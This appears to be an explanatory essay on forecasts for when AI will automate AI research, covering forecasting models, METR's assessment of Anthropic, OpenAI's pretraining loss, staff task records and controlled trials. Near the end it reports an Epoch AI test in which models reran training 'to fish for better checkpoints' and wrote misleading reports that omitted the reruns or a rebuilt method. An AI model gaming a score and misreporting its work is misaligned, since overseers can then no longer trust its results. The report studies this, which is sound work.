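| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The research taste method puts SAR in 2027, even though it assumes that progress continues at its new, faster pace without speeding up further. Its earlier date changes by only two months depending on whether it uses single best guesses for the parameters or allows for uncertainty in them. The method's weak point is that research taste is hard to measure, and nobody knows whether AI's will improve at a steady rate until it exceeds the best people's.

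The labour uplift method gives the latest date. The authors suspect that uplift will grow faster than exponentially as the last tasks are automated, but also that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. The automation method has a similar limitation to the first two because it leaves out any speedup from automation itself.

AI's help with research seems to have grown faster than its general capabilities, so each ECI point must now bring a larger gain in that help than it used to. The ECI method assumes that the gain per point will keep growing in a straight line. It predicts that SAR will arrive in December 2027 if employees' estimates are right, or in July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, because the recent rise would then have been steeper.

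In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence is about a year away if there is a software-only singularity, and SAR has to come first. The model assumes such a singularity, so it can't be evidence that one will happen.

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The resulting date is so early because in most of these simulations AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because the speedup had been growing more slowly in the simulations that remained.

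These six methods are not fully independent because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and on data from one company. A mistake in either could shift most of the dates together. Even so, Lifland moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi.

Others have also moved towards very short timelines. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year unless companies slow down.

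### A result that the model thought unlikely

The AI Futures Model had assigned a very low probability to METR's finding. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, it gave a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Events this unlikely do sometimes happen, but the result should reduce confidence in the model.

Suppose someone was 80% sure the model was about right, and thought an acceleration this large had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. By Bayes' rule, seeing one should cut their confidence in the model to about 44%. Their confidence should fall less than this, because METR's figure for the acceleration is an estimate and may be too high. Anyone who still trusts the model has a reason to think the true figure is below 1.7.

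The surprise is a particular problem for the filtered forecast, which discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations and relies on the few extreme ones left. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, those simulations may also be wrong about the next few months. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

This is no reason to return to the previous dates, because the model erred by expecting too little acceleration. But the group now considers its first model too fast, and the replacement looked too slow within a year. Errors in both directions are a good reason to spread probability more widely than the February 2027 result suggests. Zvi makes the related point that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date dramatically. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if SAR were still some way off at the end of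 2028 without any deliberate slowdown.

### A simpler and more cautious model

Kwa's alternative, published in February, has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use the time horizon. It combines the formula above with Amdahl's law:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

*L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so *L* is divided by 1 − *f*. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and computing power contribute. As software and computing power improve, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

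This is deliberately cautious. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI eventually does every coding task. Its authors think a limit of exactly 100% would be unrealistic, because people would then always be better at some important tasks. Kwa finds 105% somewhat arbitrary. He also leaves out research taste and any faster-than-exponential growth in capabilities.

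The model in Kwa's METR note gives a median date of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and projects that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. He spent only about 15 hours on the model, and its parameter values are educated guesses.

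The model produces these dates without a software-only singularity. Kwa puts α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and β between 0.3 and 1, so β is almost always larger, and with fixed computing power the feedback loop would fade. Most of the sustained growth comes from companies adding chips and staff. Research could therefore be automated in the early 2030s even if the feedback loop is weak, but TED-AI in 2027 is much harder to reach without a strong one.

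METR's later estimate fits this model badly. If α is a quarter, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 requires AI to be doing about 88% of research tasks, compared with Kwa's estimate of 25–50% for January 2026. With middle values for the other parameters, the model predicts 88% around the end of 2028. Anthropic may have reached that level two years early, which would support the short forecasts. But METR may have overestimated the acceleration, or AI may be helping in ways that the model omits, such as by choosing better experiments.

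### Erdil and the limits of computing power

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a prominent recent critic of the idea that AI research will soon accelerate on its own. In late November, Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

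Erdil says most of their disagreement is about the software-only singularity. For it to happen, AI researchers would have to get far more out of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data, and keep doing so through many tenfold improvements. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that, and gives the singularity a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. He still expects rapid progress of the ordinary kind. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

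Better researchers might not be enough to speed up AI research, because experiments also need computing power. To find out whether a new training method works, a company has to train models with it, which occupies chips for hours or weeks. A thousand brilliant researchers sharing the chips of ten would spend most of their time waiting to use them. They could think harder about which experiments to run, but many ideas that seem promising fail when tested.

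Economists describe this with a formula for how well one input can replace another:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*R* is research output and *a* is the weight of labour. ρ (rho) measures how well labour can replace computing power. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes L^a · C^(1−a), the version Kwa uses. According to METR's note, the median estimate of ρ in the AI Futures Model is −0.15. The table assumes that *a* is a quarter and computing power stays fixed.

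| Increase in research labour | Gain in output, ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.8 times | 1.3 times |

If ρ is near zero, computing power barely limits the early part of an intelligence explosion, though it may severely limit the later part. If ρ is −1, the explosion hardly starts. Past data don't show which value is right. AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much progress either would have brought alone.

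*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. About half of AI's improvement since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if those improved ten times as fast and computing power stopped growing, AI as a whole would still improve five times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the tenfold speed-up, which critics doubt researchers could achieve without more chips. *AI 2027* adds that intelligence can save computing power in many small ways. For example, an AI might stop a failing experiment early or learn the same thing from a smaller experiment. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research, although it can do this only a few times.

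A strong bottleneck, with ρ near −1, is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. Under the table's assumptions, no amount of extra labour could then speed up research by a factor of 1.7. Either labour matters more than a bottleneck this strong implies, or AI is also improving the choice of experiments, or something else explains the speed-up.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, suggests one such explanation in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). METR ruled out larger training runs as the cause, but Anthropic also uses far more computing power than before to run the AI that writes its code, designs experiments and produces training data. If so, how much AI helps depends on how many chips the company can afford. Ball calls this weak recursion, in which a technology helps make more of itself, as iron tools once helped smiths make more iron. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion but almost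 none of strong recursion, in which AI plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself.

Kokotajlo thinks the second kind is close, and expects progress to accelerate a lot once AI has taken over the research. Current AI needs far more data than people do to learn something new. Erdil treats this limitation as a lasting constraint, while Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove it fairly quickly.

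### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel's view used to be closer to Erdil's. For about a year and a half he argued that AI's inability to learn on the job as people do would hold it back, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

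Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's objection that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. He replies that AI solved the problem anyway, and that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians often value a proof mainly for the ideas in it, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a method improves its models and doesn't much mind if nobody can explain why.

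His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because its central component already existed. If many advances come from persistently trying combinations of known ideas, AI may find a large number that people have missed.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader, Cindy Wu, who thinks Patel has skipped the hardest part: a company must first turn a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game, and find the data to train for it. Patel replies that useful measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements also tend to spread beyond the task they were made for. Researchers invented the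 transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

Patel and his colleagues compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. If so, AI that is good at machine learning could make many of the same improvements.

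Another reader, who uses AI at work every day, sees nothing like the abilities Patel describes. Patel largely agrees about present models, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He forecasts that automated research will fit into one year as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting models will also be good at ordinary work.

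Mathematics is an imperfect guide to how fast AI could advance AI research, because proofs are easier to check than training methods. A computer can verify a formal proof without training anything, so AI can try thousands of approaches using little computing power beyond what it needs to generate them. Testing a new training method requires an experiment, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Patel's comparison of datasets and designs alone used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, perhaps as much as $100,000. His evidence therefore better supports the claim that AI will soon have the skills of a good AI researcher than the claim that a year of such research would produce superintelligence.

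## Measurements from inside AI companies

The November forecasts depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Outsiders can't easily tell, because AI companies test their best models in private and rarely publish records of their own work. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed more than usual. OpenAI's pretraining figures and METR's study of Anthropic both suggest that progress has sped up sharply. But OpenAI's and Google's records of how often AI completes the tasks staff give it are much less impressive.

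### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

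METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted by Zvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To detect a speed-up, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR got a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of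 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Some of the evidence comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, published in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

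After considering the index alongside everything else METR had seen, most of the staff on the project concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

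METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no clear evidence of one. However, METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

One reason to take METR's assessment seriously is that it surprised the people who made it. METR explains that a marked acceleration would normally be unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. As with Hassabis's change of mind, a finding of rapid acceleration is more informative from METR than from people who had predicted it.

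### How firm the twofold estimate is

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's assessment. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what is missing: estimates of the speed-up in training, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and a breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms.

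Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Zvi infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to fit it together.

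The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also understates the uncertainty in the published measurement. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because the earlier figures for Anthropic are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

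A ratio of this kind depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. For example, if Anthropic's index rose 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, the ratio would be 1.9. Compared with a more normal earlier pace of 13.5 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.4. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. This fits Naam's view that the company was catching up with its rivals.

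The difference matters for forecasts that start from METR's estimate. If the total acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, AI's contribution is about 1.3, down from the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used.

The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, which METR lists as one reason its estimate might be too high. But METR says the estimate might also be too low, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects and some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

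### What Anthropic's staff report

Employees give much larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

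In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

People may report their speed correctly and still overstate the value of the extra work. METR (2026) separated speed from value in a survey of AI users, also published in May. Someone who has AI make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts. But if only two were worth making, the gain in value is at most twofold. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI lets people do more valuable work.

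Even an accurate twelvefold gain in productivity would be weak evidence about the pace of progress. Under the previous section's rule that progress rises with the fourth root of research labour, 12 times the labour makes progress 1.9 times as fast. That is very close to METR's result, but the fourth root (an exponent of 0.25) is an assumption. Kwa considered exponents from about 0.1 to 0.35 plausible, and across that range the same gain makes progress 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast. If the staff overestimate their productivity by a factor of three, the fourth-root rule makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.

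Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase implies coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, on every standard economic model he tried. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code hasn't become more verbose. Both assumptions are doubtful when AI writes most of the lines, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

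### Whether spending explains the speed-up

The economists Imas and Garicano, whom Naam cites in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, find that extra resources appear to explain much of the acceleration. Suppose a company normally doubles its staff and chips every year, then quadruples them in one year. Its progress might be twice as fast that year even if AI were no more helpful than before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. But a company can also spend more on researchers, experiments, training data and the AI agents that its researchers use.

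Spending on agents makes the two explanations hard to separate. When a company pays for more chips to run more copies of Claude, and those copies write more code, METR would attribute the result to help from AI, while an economist could attribute it to higher spending. The economists' finding therefore doesn't contradict METR's 80%.

Which cause is more important matters a great deal for the next two or three years, though. If the acceleration comes mainly from better models, each new model should speed up development of the next. If it comes mainly from Anthropic buying more of everything, it will last only as long as the company's budget keeps growing at the new rate.

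### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which means about doubling its pace. In August, the company's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a twofold one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

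METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it, based on Anthropic's own wording.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", and specifically not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. METR's central figures could support this distinction, because they put the total acceleration at twofold and AI's part at about 1.7, which is below two. But the range for the total, 1.3 to 3, is too wide to say with confidence whether AI's part is above or below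 two.

The announcement shows that Anthropic expects AI to at least double the company's pace of research soon. It adds little to METR's assessment as evidence about the present, since both use Anthropic's data.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. This measurement doesn't depend on a collection of test questions.

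A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *p_N*, its loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. OpenAI measures the loss on part of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

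GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, which corresponds to a probability of 40%. In 2026 OpenAI reached a loss below 0.8, and its models started producing major results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Small drops in loss have a large effect over a long passage because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. Over 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

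*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the new pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old pace.

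This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. As Zvi points out, the loss hardly moved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet the models became far more capable. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining this limitation. IT之家 gives the losses and AECI scores of four OpenAI models from the period when the loss was flat.

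| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest capability score. The old pace of 0.022 a year therefore greatly understates how fast AI was improving before 2026, and comparing recent progress with it exaggerates the change.

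It is also unclear whether the new pace will last. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's new model of about March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the fairest measure is the average pace over the whole period. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, or about 0.06 a year. At that rate, it would take about another year to reach 0.70.

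OpenAI largely supports this explanation. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR, by contrast, guesses that AI causes 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or METR and Pachocki may divide the credit differently. Either way, OpenAI's curve is weak evidence that AI was already driving progress in early 2026.

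Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but agrees it is possible, partly because OpenAI has little held-out data. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve too flat. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026, two years later.

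With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same data, with the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819. That is close to the loss of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's 0.91, which makes it less likely that the fall comes from some quirk of OpenAI's own training. Microsoft works closely with OpenAI, so the check isn't fully independent.

Pachocki's forecast goes well beyond what the curve shows. He writes that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see" a rapid run of fundamental advances in pretraining like the one in mathematics. He reasons that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years, though he grants that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. He gives no probability, and "conceivably" makes the statement almost impossible to refute. The forecast is useful as evidence that somebody with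 full access to OpenAI's data takes the possibility seriously.

### How AI does on the staff's own tasks

Naam thinks forecasters should pay more attention to what happens when employees give AI real work. In September, OpenAI published its agents' success rates on staff tasks of different lengths for each month from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. In November, OpenAI extended its series and revised its method.

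Naam uses these records to calculate how long a task can be before AI's success rate drops below 80%. The limit is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. *AI 2027* had forecast task lengths more than 100 times those found in the companies' records.

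Some of this gap comes from the benchmark estimates, which Naam derived from capability scores rather than direct tests. The longest 80% horizon in METR's May results was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview, only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. However, OpenAI's newest models are better than Mythos Preview, so a fair comparison would give a larger ratio.

The choice of an 80% success rate also makes a big difference. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably about two hours. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least eight times as long. An AI that completes half of its two-hour tasks but can't reach 80% on tasks longer than 16 minutes must often fail for reasons that have little to do with the length of the task.

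Failures of that kind greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's curve shows 50% success on 16-hour tasks and 80% on tasks of about three hours. If 10% of real tasks failed whatever their length, because the request was unclear or the AI lacked a password, the AI would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. It could do that only on tasks of up to about 80 minutes. If 15% of tasks failed this way, the limit would drop to about 35 minutes. At 20%, the AI would have to succeed at all the others, and no task is short enough for that. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures from OpenAI's figure, but it requires a guess about how common they are.

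Employees also choose which tasks to give AI. If they choose only tasks they expect it to manage, the success rate overstates its ability. As the models improve, employees may give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, so the success rate can stay flat while the AI gets better.

### Why the growth rate matters more than the gap

AI closes a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, since 2^5 is 32. That takes about 18 months if AI doubles every 3.5 months, or about three years if it doubles every seven. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

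His more serious argument is about growth. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The table shows how the growth rate could affect the date at which AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person a work-month. It starts in October 2026 from a horizon of either 16 minutes or about nine hours, the benchmark estimate. The 12-month row is only an illustration of slow growth.

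| Doubling time | Starting from nine hours | Starting from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| 12 months | Early 2031 | Early 2036 |

At the fast pace, the gap delays the milestone by a year and a half. With a starting point of 16 minutes, growth at the slow pace instead of the fast one delays it by more than six years. If Naam is right about the growth rate, AI will not reliably do month-long research tasks within three years, and the short forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) are unlikely to be right.

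But four months is a very short time over which to estimate a growth rate. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, the horizon should have risen by a factor of about 2.2 between June and October, and a modest shift in the kind of work staff gave to AI could hide a rise of that size. Naam has good evidence that the horizon is currently short, but much weaker evidence that it is rising slowly.

### Whether the records conflict

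A company could double its pace of research with AI that is reliable only on tasks that take a person 16 minutes or less. For example, an engineer might have 20 jobs that would each take her 15 minutes, or five hours in all. She gives them to an AI that succeeds at 80% of them, and spends an hour writing the requests and checking the results, at three minutes per job. She spends another hour doing the four failed jobs herself. She finishes in two hours instead of five, which is two and a half times as fast.

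Anthropic's researchers told METR they work in roughly this way, with AI assisting people who stay in charge. So a twofold acceleration at Anthropic does not contradict the short horizons at OpenAI and Google. METR measured how fast a company's models are improving on tasks with clear answers, while Naam's figures describe how reliably AI completes whatever employees ask of it.

SAR, by contrast, requires AI to do the research without the engineer. If a project has ten consecutive steps, and AI gets each one right 80% of the time with nobody checking, the whole project succeeds only 11% of the time. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better, but the task records suggest that current models don't do this dependably. The records are therefore stronger evidence against an early SAR than against the acceleration that METR found.

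The two kinds of evidence would conflict if Anthropic's index kept rising at its new pace for another year while success on staff tasks barely improved. That would mean progress on checkable work carries over poorly to the rest of research. Nobody can yet make this comparison within one company, because Anthropic hasn't published task records as detailed as OpenAI's, an omission Naam calls irresponsible, and METR hasn't made a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google.

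## Controlled tests of AI on research work

In a controlled test, researchers set the task, time and budget in advance, then compare AI's work with people's, or people who have AI with people who don't. A company's own records lack this comparison, so they can't show how fast its research would have gone without AI. The tests so far are small. In most of them, AI handles the programming and experiments well but chooses weak ideas or misjudges its own results.

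### Whether AI makes experienced programmers faster

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers could not distort the result.

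Developers took 19% longer to complete jobs with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so even the most favourable end was far from the time saving they believed they had made. The developers already knew their code very well, and they lost time checking and correcting AI's suggestions, more than half of which they rejected.

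The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the models tested are almost two years old. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters for surveys like the one in which Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold gain in productivity, but an error of the same proportion would only reduce that estimate to eightfold.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took part, and AI now cut their time by an estimated 18%. For 47 new recruits the estimate was 4%. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial for this reason, and 30–50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

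Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI saves her 25% of her time. If she keeps three of the five jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 14%. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any single job had taken. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Newer models will make this kind of trial harder to run, because the more AI helps, the fewer good programmers will agree to work without it.

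### Inventing a training method

The developer trials measured how much AI helps people. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone requires AI that can do the research itself. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI directly tested whether models can do this by giving two of them a problem that human researchers had recently solved (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

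The two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then measured how much of SDPO's improvement each model matched.

Sol achieved 15% of the human gain. For example, if the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's method would have scored 51.5. A generous assessment puts Sol's share at 35%, but its method also made training much slower, which the 15% figure takes into account. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods available to Sol. Fable 5 made no useful improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), the longer report of the same name, puts Fable 5's share of the human gain at 2%.

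When they got stuck, both models also repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. In the invented example above, if luck typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which would look like 15% of the human gain. Epoch AI excluded improvements of this kind. The reruns were deliberate, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Both models' reports were misleading, because Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out.

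While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its report didn't mention that it had done so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments failed. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

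A human researcher might also have done badly on the main task. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it worked, and researchers try many ideas that never lead to a paper. The test had no human comparison group with the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours, so 15% may not be far below what a typical researcher would achieve. This doesn't excuse the misleading reports or the failure to match a method the model could read about.

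### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less precise task. They found two research teams whose papers were under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it started with. They gave an AI agent each team's central question, without the answer, and asked it to write a paper good enough for the conference. A member of each team then helped judge the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

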